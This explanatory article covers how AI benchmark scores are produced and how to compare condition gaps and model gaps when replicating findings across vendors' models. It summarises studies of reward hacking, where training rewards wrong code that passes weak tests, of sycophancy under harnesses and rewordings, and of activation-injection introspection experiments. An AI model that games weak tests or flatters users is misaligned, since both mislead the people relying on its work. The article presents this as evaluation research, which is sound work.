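# Testing AI evaluation findings on several vendors' models, and reading the gaps between them

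## What a benchmark score measures, and the two kinds of gap

A benchmark is a standardised test for AI models, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Vendors, the companies that train and release the models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot), publish benchmark scores with each new model. Researchers also use benchmarks to study how models fail, often starting with a single vendor's model. For example, they might reword the questions and find that the score falls. Other researchers then repeat the test on other vendors' models and compare the drops, which might be fifteen points for one model and three for another. How to interpret that difference depends on what the scores measure.

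The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. A bench mark was a groove in a surface that supported a levelling rod, and surveyors measured heights from it (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). An AI benchmark has a test dataset, which pairs each input with the desired output, and a metric, which turns a model's outputs into a number. The dataset should be separate from the model's training data. Researchers use the term contamination when test questions or their answers get into the training data, and the score may then be too high.

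Contamination is hard to rule out because most benchmarks are public. The rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. The field advanced anyway, and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, author of a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in an interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026). He considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

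### From one question to a score

This section uses a single question from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, as an example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the vendors, uses the same test as the running example in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

An evaluator first makes a prompt by putting the question into a template, which adds instructions on how to answer. Templates and default settings differ between evaluation libraries. OpenAI's simple-evals library requires the last line of the reply to be the word "Answer" and a letter, and its default temperature is 0.5. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. In the library from the research group EleutherAI, the template ends with an instruction to think step by step, and the default temperature is zero for models reached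 over the internet. Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss model and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, that spread could be chance.

Next, a piece of software called the harness, or scaffold in many sources, sends the prompt and collects the reply. It has little to do on a multiple-choice question, but much more on a long task, such as fixing a bug in a large program. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists assembling the text the model sees, handling its tool calls, retrying after errors, summarising the history when it grows too long, and stopping. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model inside a harness.

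The model usually runs on someone else's computers. The service that runs it and returns its answers is called the provider. The harness reaches the provider through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much reasoning they may do before they answer.

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the model returns text, sometimes pages of it, with a letter somewhere near the end. A pattern-matching program finds the letter and checks it against the answer key. A correct letter earns 1 and anything else earns 0, including a correct answer in a form the program cannot find. On coding benchmarks, the grader runs the model's code against a set of tests. Some benchmarks use a second language model to judge the answers.

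The score is the average of those 198 ones and zeros, so one question is worth about half a percentage point. A model's answers also vary from run to run, so Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes the mean with its standard error, a measure of how far the mean might be off.

A published score estimates how often a model, run with a particular prompt, harness, provider and settings, produces an answer that a particular grader accepts on questions like those in the benchmark. Usually only the model's name appears next to the number. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs of the same model on the same questions averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI believes that evaluation settings explain the difference but could not say which ones, because scores are often published without the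 prompt or the temperature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and a system as one or more models combined with other components. Benchmarks measure systems. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, concludes that anyone comparing two published scores is comparing systems rather than models. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models, while Liu and Han found that swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as running the same test twice.

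### Condition gaps and model gaps

A condition gap is the difference between one model's scores in two conditions, such as original and reworded questions. The drop is measured from the score in the reference condition, which is the easier or more standard of the two. A model gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports numbers for both kinds of gap. It tested six models, all now old, on original questions and on variants that used indirect references. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on the variants. The table below shows the results for two of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek's R1, with each cell labeled by a letter.

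| | Original questions (reference condition) | Reworded questions (harder condition) |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B** | A = 83.3%, Qwen's reference score | B = 68.7%, Qwen's score after rewording |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | C = 29.2%, DeepSeek's reference score | D = 26.0%, DeepSeek's score after rewording |

Qwen's condition gap (A − B) is 14.6 points, and DeepSeek's (C − D) is 3.2 points. The model gap is 54.1 points on the original questions (A − C) and 42.7 points on the reworded ones (B − D).

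Cross-vendor comparisons often go one step further and set one drop against the other:

(A − B) − (C − D) = 14.6 − 3.2 = 11.4 points.

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. The same four numbers can be rearranged without changing the result:

(A − C) − (B − D) = 54.1 − 42.7 = 11.4 points.

"Qwen lost 11.4 points more than DeepSeek" and "Qwen's lead shrank by 11.4 points" state the same fact but leave very different impressions. The first makes DeepSeek-R1 sound more robust, and a reader who sees only the two drops may conclude that it is. The second makes it clear that Qwen was far ahead and still leads by more than 40 points, even on the questions that lowered its score. The paper treats DeepSeek's small drop as an anomaly, not a sign of robust reasoning, because a model that starts at 29% has few points to lose.

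Published comparisons of drops are common. For example, *Brittlebench* (2026) puts the mean drop from paraphrasing across six multiple-choice benchmarks at 0.38% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval 0.00 to 1.49) and 5.66% for OpenAI's GPT-5 (0.69 to 12.35). The intervals overlap, and even if they didn't, the two drops alone would not be enough to fill in any cell of a table like the one above.

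A condition gap can also run in opposite directions for different models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, first directly and then inside a map-reduce harness. On the same test items, the harness lowered the measured safety of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. Only one of the two models dropped, so they can't be compared by the size of their drop.

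### Floor, ceiling and chance

Scores have limits, and differences shrink near them. The lowest score a test can register is its floor and the highest is its ceiling.

On a multiple-choice test, the practical floor is the chance score, the average result of blind guessing. With four options it is 25%. If the number of options varies, the chance score is the average of 1/k over all the questions, where k is the number of options for each one. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) calculates a chance score of 28% for its exam questions this way. Two of the smaller models it tested, Mathstral and a LLaMA model, scored 21.94% and 31.01%, neither significantly better than guessing, so there would be little point in measuring how far their scores drop when the questions are reworded.

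A model can score below chance even if it knows no less than a random guesser. Epoch AI lists Yi-34B-Chat at 15% and open-mistral-7b at 13% on GPQA Diamond, well below the 25% expected from random guessing. They scored this low because they often failed to give answers in the required format, and those answers received no credit.

Some evaluators correct for guessing, usually with the formula (s − c) / (1 − c), where s is the score and c the chance score, both as fractions. The formula maps chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1, so 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 50%. This correction can change the gap between two models. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests 28 models on current Australian clinical policy, reports chance-adjusted scores next to the raw ones. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash goes from 79.6 to 77.3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 60.6 to 57.4, which widens the gap from 19.0 points to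 19.9. The change is small, but both models score far above chance.

The ceiling is 100%, or somewhat less if the answer key contains mistakes. When the best models score close to it, evaluators call the benchmark saturated. GPQA took a long time to reach that point, but Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declared it "clearly saturated" in May. Two strong models with nearly equal GPQA scores may still differ considerably in ability, because the test has no harder questions to separate them.

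### Open-weight and closed models

Who can run these tests depends on whether the vendor publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. If the weights are available for download, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can run it, keep a copy, and run exactly the same model again next year. DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight. The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send requests and read the replies, on the vendor's terms and for as long as it offers the model.

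In one study, Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own machines but could reach Claude Opus 5.5 only through Anthropic's interface.

Most people don't run open-weight models themselves either. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* distinguishes the developers that train a model from the providers that offer it commercially, and one open-weight model may have several providers. Whose copy the evaluator tested is therefore in question more often for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

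### Replicating across model families

A model family is a group of models from one vendor that share a lineage of architecture, data and training. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 open-weight models from five families, notes that members of a family typically share features such as the pre-training method and differ in others, such as size. A second Qwen model is therefore a weak check on a result from the first, because both may share the quirk of the training data that produced it. Replicating a finding across model families means running the same test, with as few changes as possible, on models that do not share that history.

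The replication can answer two questions. The first is whether the effect is general. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 re-analyse published studies, and the model reached the original conclusion in 80% of them. GPT-5.5 did so in 81%, and GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese vendor Zhipu, in 83%, so the result is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. The models differed more on a stricter criterion, whether the effect size almost exactly matched the published one, with rates of 24% for Claude, 34% for GPT-5.5 and 31% for GLM-5.1.

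The second question, whether the size of the effect differs by vendor, is much harder to answer. A researcher can show that an effect is general by finding it in each model separately. Showing that it is larger in one vendor's model than in another's requires comparing condition gaps, and that comparison depends on all four cells of the table and everything that might have influenced any of them.

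*Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) answers the first question clearly and the second less clearly. It tested the same procedure, sampling many answers and voting among clusters of them, on small models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma). Maths accuracy rose in every family, but the gains ranged from 10 to 29 points. Single-answer accuracy, the reference score here, ranged from 19% to 59%, so the three models had different amounts of room to improve.

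Sometimes a model doesn't show the effect at all. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) studied groups of cloned AI agents and measured the difference between two experimental conditions, first on a Qwen model and then on other vendors' models. In one scenario the difference was 0.49 for Qwen, 1.06 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.08 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.02 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1-mini showed a statistically significant difference of 0.38 in the study's other scenario, so its near-zero result in the first doesn't establish that the model lacks the effect in general.

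## How a finding from one model is tested on other vendors' models

When a result from one vendor's model is weaker on another's, the two tests usually differ in more than the vendor. The second may also have used a smaller model, a different interface or a stricter grader. Careful design can remove some of these differences, but others remain because people outside the original vendor can't access parts of the original experiment.

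### Claims and criteria

"Language models are sensitive to rewording" is a poor claim to replicate, since almost any result would fit it. A testable version specifies the effect, its size and the models it should hold for. For example, the claim could be that rewording the questions lowers accuracy by at least three points in any model that scores above 60% on the originals. A model that reliably goes from 75% to 74% would count against this claim. The 60% condition excludes models that score too low to lose much.

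The researcher also needs to decide in advance what will count as success. With several models, prompts and benchmarks to choose from, some comparison will usually come out as hoped. Preregistration, in which the researcher writes down and dates the criteria and the planned analysis before the data exist, guards against this.

Suppose the original study found a drop of 10 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 12. A repeat on another vendor's model could come out in five ways (the numbers are invented):

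| Outcome | Drop in the second model (95% interval) | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction and size | 9 points (7 to 11) | The effect and its rough size hold for both models |
| Same direction only | 3 points (1 to 5) | The effect is there, but its size depends on the model or the set-up |
| Absent | 0 points (−1 to 1) | Any effect under these conditions is far smaller than the original |
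| Reversed | −6 points (−8 to −4) | Rewording raised the score |
| Uninterpretable | 0 points (−11 to 11), or any drop from a reference score near chance | Nothing yet |

An absent effect and an uninterpretable result can have the same point estimate. Researchers can tell them apart by checking the width of the interval around the estimate and whether there is evidence that the model could do the task at all.

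Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the criteria for a cross-family replication in this way. Developers often train coding models by rewarding every program that passes a set of tests, which means they also reward some wrong programs when the tests are weak. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks with about three tests each, and trained another copy with a separate set of about 105 tests per task. A program that passed the weak tests but failed the larger set counted as a false positive. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the untrained model to see which tasks had tests that let wrong programs pass. This audit took little compute and predicted well where training would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks.

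Before collecting any data on other model families, Zhang registered three criteria for a replication and named a DeepSeek model as the deciding test. First, at least 10% of the rewarded false positives had to be genuinely wrong code, rather than correct code that a faulty extra test had rejected. Second, the audit had to track the false positives task by task. Third, false positives had to make up a larger share of the reward on leaky tasks than on clean ones. A Llama model served as a further check.

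| | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters (original) | DeepSeek, 1.3 billion (deciding) | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuinely wrong code among false positives | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false-positive share on leaky tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Cost of the weak tests on new leaky tasks | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | positive, but too uncertain to call |

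The DeepSeek model met all three criteria. The 10% threshold was low, though, so passing it shows that the problem exists in the second family but gives little evidence of whether it is equally large. Zhang claims only that the problem exists there. The Llama figure looks higher than the others, but Zhang had audited it least. The Qwen figure fell from 68.8% to 47.6% as Zhang refined the rules for what counts as wrong code. This 21-point drop came from grading alone and is larger than the 15-point gap between Qwen and Llama.

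The result in the last row of the table, for tasks that Zhang kept out of training, did not replicate, though it was not among the criteria. On the leaky held-out tasks, training with weak tests seemed to hurt the Qwen model and help the DeepSeek model. Zhang also compared the effect on each of the 128 held-out tasks between DeepSeek and Llama and found a correlation of −0.216. The average effect was close to zero, so the task-level differences may be mostly noise and the minus sign probably means little. Zhang warns that a correlation between such numbers carries little information. Still, nobody could use these results to predict which tasks the next model would get wrong. The audit's leakiness scores for individual tasks transferred much better, correlating at 0.69 to 0.75 between model families.

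### Separating the vendor from the task and the model's strength

Zhang's three models are all small and close in size, so size probably doesn't explain the differences between them. Many cross-vendor comparisons lack this advantage. If the original model is large and closed and the second is small and open-weight, the two differ in vendor, size and access. Testing several models per vendor, with overlapping strengths, helps to separate the effects of these factors.

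The task can also change along with the vendor, as it did in the decision-making studies described in *Factorial Synthesis* (Helzner, 2026). Helzner used a parameter called alpha to measure how strongly a model's choices favour the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best average outcome given the model's own probabilities and values. A higher alpha means more consistent choices. In the first study, OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted insurance claims, and alpha fell as Helzner raised the temperature. In the second, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose between Ellsberg gambles, which are bets with partly unknown odds. Alpha did not show the same decline, and there was no way to tell whether the model or the task was responsible.

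Helzner then ran the two missing combinations. The table shows the change in alpha per unit of temperature, with 90% intervals and the estimated probability that alpha declines.

| | Insurance claims | Ellsberg gambles |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | −30.8 (−65.5 to −8.3), probability 0.99 | −48.0 (−90.2 to −12.5), probability 0.98 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | −3.6 (−53.6 to 38.5), probability 0.56 | −18.8 (−65.3 to 24.5), probability 0.77 |

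The probabilities in the table compare each slope with zero, so they don't establish that GPT-4o has the effect and Claude doesn't. Testing whether the models differ requires comparing their slopes with each other. Helzner did this and put the probability that GPT-4o declines more steeply at 0.82 for insurance and 0.80 for the gambles. Those odds of roughly four to one are suggestive, but the probabilities are well below the 0.98 and 0.99 in the top row.

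GPT-4o's insurance slope of −30.8 lies well inside Claude's interval, so the data are compatible with Claude declining just as fast. The estimate of Claude's slope is too imprecise to establish a difference between the models. The estimated difference between the slopes includes the uncertainty in both.

Temperature settings are also hard to compare, because OpenAI's scale runs from 0 to 2 and Anthropic's from 0 to 1. Helzner had tested GPT-4o up to 1.5, a setting that Claude doesn't offer. The full report, *2×2 Factorial Synthesis* (2026), repeats the comparison without the 1.5 runs. For insurance, the probability that GPT-4o declines more steeply than Claude stays at 0.82. For the gambles, it falls to 0.61, and the probability that GPT-4o declines at all falls from 0.98 to 0.77, the same as Claude's. Part of that fall comes from having less data, but the contrast on the gambles still depends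 heavily on runs at a temperature that only GPT-4o offers. Nobody knows whether a temperature of 0.7 produces the same amount of randomness in both companies' models.

Claude's alpha on the insurance task was also lower at temperature zero, at about 28 compared with about 128 for GPT-4o. Alpha can't go below zero, so Claude's could not have fallen at GPT-4o's rate over Claude's whole temperature range. Helzner ran the extra combinations only after the replication failed, did not preregister them, and calls the analysis exploratory.

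Testing more models does not help much if each one is measured poorly. In 2026 a small team spent five days testing whether stronger models are less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. They chose 14 models with a wide range of scores on a capability index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single estimate of ability. The team used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations of each prompt, from typos to changes of tone. They compared the answers on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy, and found no clear link between capability and sensitivity.

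The apparent lack of an effect is probably uninterpretable, because the three tests had only seven base prompts between them, each variation ran only four times, and many models scored close to the minimum or maximum before any rewording. Presenting a question as hypothetical did make the models more sycophantic, especially the weaker ones. But a few weak Llama models produced most of that trend, so it could reflect something about Llama rather than capability.

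### Copying the test

A replicator can copy prompts, tools and grading rules because they are text and code. Settings need more thought, because the same value can affect two models differently. In a side study, Zhang had two models write code with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the word pieces in which models read and write. One of them, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, reasons in hidden text before it answers, and that text counted against the limit. In a pilot run, 13 of its 40 answers (32.5%) came back empty, compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Zhang doubled MiMo's limit, and the empty answers disappeared. The unequal limits made the comparison fairer, because at the original limit it would have largely measured the length of MiMo's hidden reasoning.

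Hidden reasoning also limits which findings a researcher can replicate. A researcher can test a finding about what a model writes while it reasons on another vendor's model only if that vendor shows the reasoning text. Vendors also use different chat formats. They train their models with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins, so a copied conversation may need different markers to work as intended.

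The replicator should then check that each model understood the task. Reading a sample of the answers catches empty and off-topic ones. Control trials, which leave out the manipulation, catch a model that gives the same answer with or without it. Both checks matter most when the second model seems to show no effect, because a model that misunderstood the task can produce the same result.

### When the original model is out of reach

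Some experiments need access to a model's activations, the numbers each of its layers computes as it processes text. Only the vendor has this access for a closed model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used it at Anthropic to test whether Claude models can notice changes to their own internal states. Lindsey recorded the activations that go with a word such as "bread", added them to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought".

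A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength, and it never reported an injected thought when Lindsey had injected nothing.

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* describes an attempt to repeat this on Meta's largest openly available Llama model. Its author copied the prompt and the four criteria and ran 400 trials with injections, none of which succeeded. At low strengths, the model wrote normally and did not mention the injected concept. At high strengths, it named the concept in the middle of gibberish. Extra runs at other layers and strengths also failed. The author tentatively concluded that the ability comes from something specific in Anthropic's training.

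In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) had already found part of the effect in the same Llama model. They tested the model with 821 concepts, and it reported an injected thought in up to 31.7% of its coherent replies and in none of the 50 control trials.

| Study and model | Concepts | Layers | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | Whole depth; best about two thirds of the way through | Claude Sonnet 4, four criteria | About 20% success at the best setting |
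| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* | 2 | 70, 84, 90 and 100, out of 126 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, four criteria | 0 of 400 in the main runs |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | 20 to 90, in steps of 10; best at 30 | Claude 3 Haiku, lenient on concepts | Thought reported in 4.3% to 31.7% of coherent replies, right concept in 0.7% to 12.9% |

The choice of layer may explain much of the failure. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30 and their lowest detection rate, 4.3%, at layer 70. The unsuccessful attempt tried layers from 70 up, because Lindsey's best layer in Claude was about two thirds of the way through the model. That was a sensible guess, but the best layer in one model may not be the best in another.

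The two concepts, "love" and "all caps", are another weak point. Neither is among the 50 words used to get Lindsey's 20% figure, although "all caps" appears in Lindsey's paper as a hand-picked example. Models detect some concepts much more easily than others, and two concepts are too few to average out these differences. Each combination of concept, strength and prompt also had only 20 trials, so zero successes is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

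To save money, the author also had to run a compressed version of Llama, with its weights stored at lower precision. The author could not rule out that compression changed the effect.

None of this proves that Llama would pass Lindsey's full test. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages, their judge accepted related words as correct answers, and they did not apply the four criteria together. Llama also often reported a thought but named the wrong concept, most commonly "apple". So Llama may be able to tell that something is unusual but fail a test that also requires it to name the concept. If so, both Llama results are correct and differ only because the tests measured different things.

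Training can also hide an effect of this kind. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which detected 10.8% of injections at a fairly low strength. When the researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They attribute the original low rate to training that teaches models to deny having thoughts. Lindsey saw something similar among Claude models. Some older ones were reluctant to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusals did better. A difference between vendors could therefore reflect what each company teaches its models to say about themselves.

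Small changes to the prompt can also create a gap between models. Requiring a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) uses another format, in which the model starts its answer with 1 for no injection or 2 for an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated a related experiment on Llama 3.3 70B and found 75.2% accuracy with one prompt and 37.9% with another that included a text in favour of AI introspection. With that text, the model reported an injection in 97% of the trials that had none.

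Control trials were essential in these experiments. Before its chat training, the Gemma model claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one. Without the controls, the 40% would have looked like a strong effect.

*Introspection or entropy?* questions what the effect means. Its author tested 14 open-weight models from five families, placing the injections at matching relative depths because the models have different numbers of layers. The test measured whether an injection pushed a model towards "yes" more on the detection question than on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The difference averaged close to zero across all the models, but individual models showed large differences in both directions, such as +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion. A researcher who had tested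 only one of these two models could easily have reported an effect for Qwen models in general, and the direction of that effect would have depended on which model they tested.

The author argues that injections make a model less certain of its answer, so a firm "no" drifts towards "yes". Lederman and Mahowald found some support for this. With injections, their Qwen model sometimes agreed that it could feel its hands, or that Donald Trump was putting thoughts into a cow. But at the layers they consider reliable, it agreed to such things less often than it reported injected thoughts, so they still believe that part of the effect is real. Researchers can therefore replicate a result across vendors and still disagree about what it means.

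### What a failed replication shows

A failed replication is evidence against the claim that an effect appears in models generally under the conditions the researcher tried. To conclude that the effect is absent from the second model, the researcher also needs an interval narrow enough to exclude an effect of the original size, and evidence that the set-up could have detected one. The best such evidence is a positive control, a related effect that the same code detects in the same model. The Llama attempt had no positive control. The model reported no injected thoughts in 80 trials without injections, so it was not reporting them at random, but these trials could not test whether the injections worked as intended.

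Lederman and Mahowald's positive result is better evidence than the 400 failures on whether Llama can detect injections at all. With good controls, one setting that works is enough to show the ability, whereas a negative result applies only to the settings someone tried.

A failure on the second model doesn't show that the original result was wrong either, because the new code may be faulty. Researchers usually check the code by running it on the original model first. If it reproduces the original number, the code is probably sound, and they can move on to other models. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this check for Lindsey's experiment. Outside researchers have the same problem with any closed model once its vendor withdraws it.

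Attributing a failure to the vendor's training takes still more evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B differ in training, in age and probably in size (Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models), so comparing one model from each company can't show which difference matters. The 14 open-weight models don't settle it either, since none of them comes from Anthropic. In the comments on the Llama post, its author described an experiment that would settle it, but that only someone at Anthropic could run. The experimenter would ask Claude about one concept while injecting another, and see whether it still says yes.

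## Why a smaller gap can come from worse performance

When a finding replicates on a second model, the researcher has two drops in score to compare. A drop can be smaller because the model scored higher on the harder version or because it scored lower on the reference version. The smaller drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model coped better with the change, though most readers will assume it does.

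Here are three invented models on a four-option test, where the chance score is 25%.

| Model | Reference score | Harder score | Drop | Points above chance | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 92% | 74% | 18 points | 67, then 49 | 26.9% |
| **B** | 58% | 50% | 8 points | 33, then 25 | 24.2% |
| **C** | 38% | 33% | 5 points | 13, then 8 | 38.5% |

C has the smallest drop, 5 points, but it started only 13 points above chance, so it lost a larger share of its margin over chance than A or B did. Someone comparing only the drops would probably call C the most robust. A has the largest drop but the highest score in both conditions. Even after the rewording, A scores 16 points more than B did on the original questions.

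### Four patterns

Suppose a model's reference score is 80% and its harder score is 65%, a drop of 15 points. Each of a second model's two scores can be higher or lower than the first model's.

| Reference score | Harder score | Example | Drop compared with 15 points | Is the second model better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | 85% to 75% | Smaller here (10), but 95% to 75% would make it larger (20) | Yes, in both conditions |
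| Higher | Lower | 85% to 60% | Always larger (here 25) | Only in the reference condition |
| Lower | Higher | 75% to 70% | Always smaller (here 5) | Only in the harder condition |
| Lower | Lower | 50% to 45% | Smaller here (5), but 75% to 55% would make it larger (20) | No, worse in both |

A model has improved on both sets of questions only if both its scores are higher. The model that scores 75% on the standard questions and 70% on the harder ones does 5 points worse on the first set and 5 points better on the second, so it is better for someone whose users mostly ask harder questions. The model that drops from 50% to 45% has the same 5-point gap but is worse on both sets.

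Three of the four patterns can produce a smaller drop, and readers can't tell which one applies if a paper reports only the drops. *Brittlebench*'s drops for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could fit any of the three. Likewise, if a vendor announces that a new version of its model has cut the drop from 15 points to 5, the new version may handle reworded questions better, or it may do worse on the original ones.

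The difference between two models' drops equals the difference between their reference scores minus the difference between their harder scores. The 50%-to-45% model's reference score is 30 points lower than the 80%-to-65% model's, and its harder score is 20 points lower, so its drop is 10 points smaller.

### Floors

Suppose a model can answer some of the questions on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest. If it can answer 90% of them, it scores 92.5%, because it also gets a quarter of the remaining 10% right by chance. Now suppose that after the questions are reworded, every model fails to answer 30% of the questions it could answer before, and picks at random on those too. This model falls to about 72%, a drop of 20 points. A model that could answer only 20% of the original questions falls from 40% to 35.5%, a drop of 4.5 points. A model that could answer none scores 25% both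 times.

In general, the drop is (1 − c) × k × f, where c is the chance score, k is the share of answers the model knows, and f is the share of that knowledge lost to the rewording. All three models have the same f, but the drop is proportional to k, so a model that knows less has a smaller drop. The last column of the first table shows f, calculated by dividing the drop by the above-chance score.

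The formula treats every answer as either known or guessed at random, so it is only a rough guide. A real model may rule out two of the options and guess between the others, or it may tend to pick a plausible wrong answer and do worse than chance. The formula also gets less reliable as the scores approach 25%, where an error of a point or two in either score can change the estimated share a lot. If C's harder score had been 35% instead of 33%, its loss would have been 23%, the smallest of the three.

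### Ceilings

Near the top of the scale, a model with a small gap is usually strong. Models often score that high now. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations that their designers expected to stay hard for years become saturated within months.

In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) encountered the ceiling when they repeated an experiment on a second vendor's model. They had built a system that reads the logs of an AI agent's runs and lists named failures, such as stopping a calculation halfway. A search procedure then uses the list to rewrite the agent. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with ordinary written feedback. The condition gap here is the extra accuracy gained by using the list instead of ordinary feedback.

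The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and the replication used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each cell below shows accuracy with ordinary feedback, followed by accuracy with the list. The share of errors removed is the gain divided by the difference between the first figure and 100%.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini | Gain | Errors removed | Gemini 3 Flash | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
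| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 88.2% to 91.7% | 3.5 | 30% | 98.8% to 99.4% | 0.6 | 50% |
| TheoremQA (mathematics) | 60.0% to 65.0% | 5.0 | 13% | 78.9% to 81.1% | 2.2 | 10% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 35.0% to 42.5% | 7.5 | 12% | 90.0% to 100.0% | 10.0 | 100% |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 87.9% to 91.9% | 4.0 | 33% | 71.7% to 86.7% | 15.0 | 53% |

On DROP, the method gained 3.5 points with GPT-5.4-mini but only 0.6 with Google's Gemini, which was already within 1.2 points of a perfect score and so could not have gained 3.5 with any method. The method removed a larger share of Gemini's errors than of GPT-5.4-mini's, but that comparison is unreliable too, because DROP had just 30 problems and, with three runs per condition, 0.6 points is probably less than one answer.

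The MMLU-Pro score reached 100%, which capped the gain, so harder questions might have shown a larger benefit. On OlympiadBench, the gain was almost four times as large with Gemini, which had more room to improve. The two sets of experiments also used different test conditions. Cemri and colleagues note that scores on several of the small benchmarks are near the maximum, and they use the replication only to show that the benefit isn't tied to one model family. The data support that claim, but they don't show which vendor's model benefits more.

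A ceiling can also be well below 100%. In another experiment, the team had five recorded attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs done through a computer's command line, and used their list of failures to pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. No selection method can succeed on a task where all five attempts failed. With attempts from a harness called ForgeCode, the method raised the success rate from 81.8% without selection to 89.9%, the highest rate possible. With attempts from Anthropic's Claude Code harness, it raised the rate from 57.5% to 72.4%, out of a possible 80.5%. The 8.1-point gain with ForgeCode was the largest possible, while the 14.9-point gain with Claude Code was about 8 points short of its maximum.

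### Failures that hit both conditions

Some failures are unrelated to what the experiment changes. A model that runs out of tokens before answering, or answers in a form the grader can't read, loses the point whether the question was original or reworded. Cemri and colleagues found many failures of both kinds in their logs. On TheoremQA, the most common failure was stopping partway through a derivation and giving an intermediate number as the answer. On OlympiadBench, it was breaking the instructions about the final answer's format.

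Failures like these lower both scores and shrink the gap between them by the same proportion. Suppose a model would fall from 80% to 64% if all its answers arrived intact, but 32.5% of them come back empty in both conditions, the rate Zhang saw in the pilot run with MiMo. The reference score becomes 54% and the score in the harder condition becomes 43.2%, so the drop shrinks from 16 points to 10.8 only because answers are missing. Refusals have the same effect when a model refuses equally often in both conditions.

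In this example, dividing by the reference score removes the distortion, because the model loses 20% of its score with or without the empty answers. This works when guessing earns nothing, but it can fail badly on a multiple-choice test, where empty answers can push a model below chance and make its above-chance score negative. It's safer to count the empty and unreadable answers and fix their cause before comparing scores.

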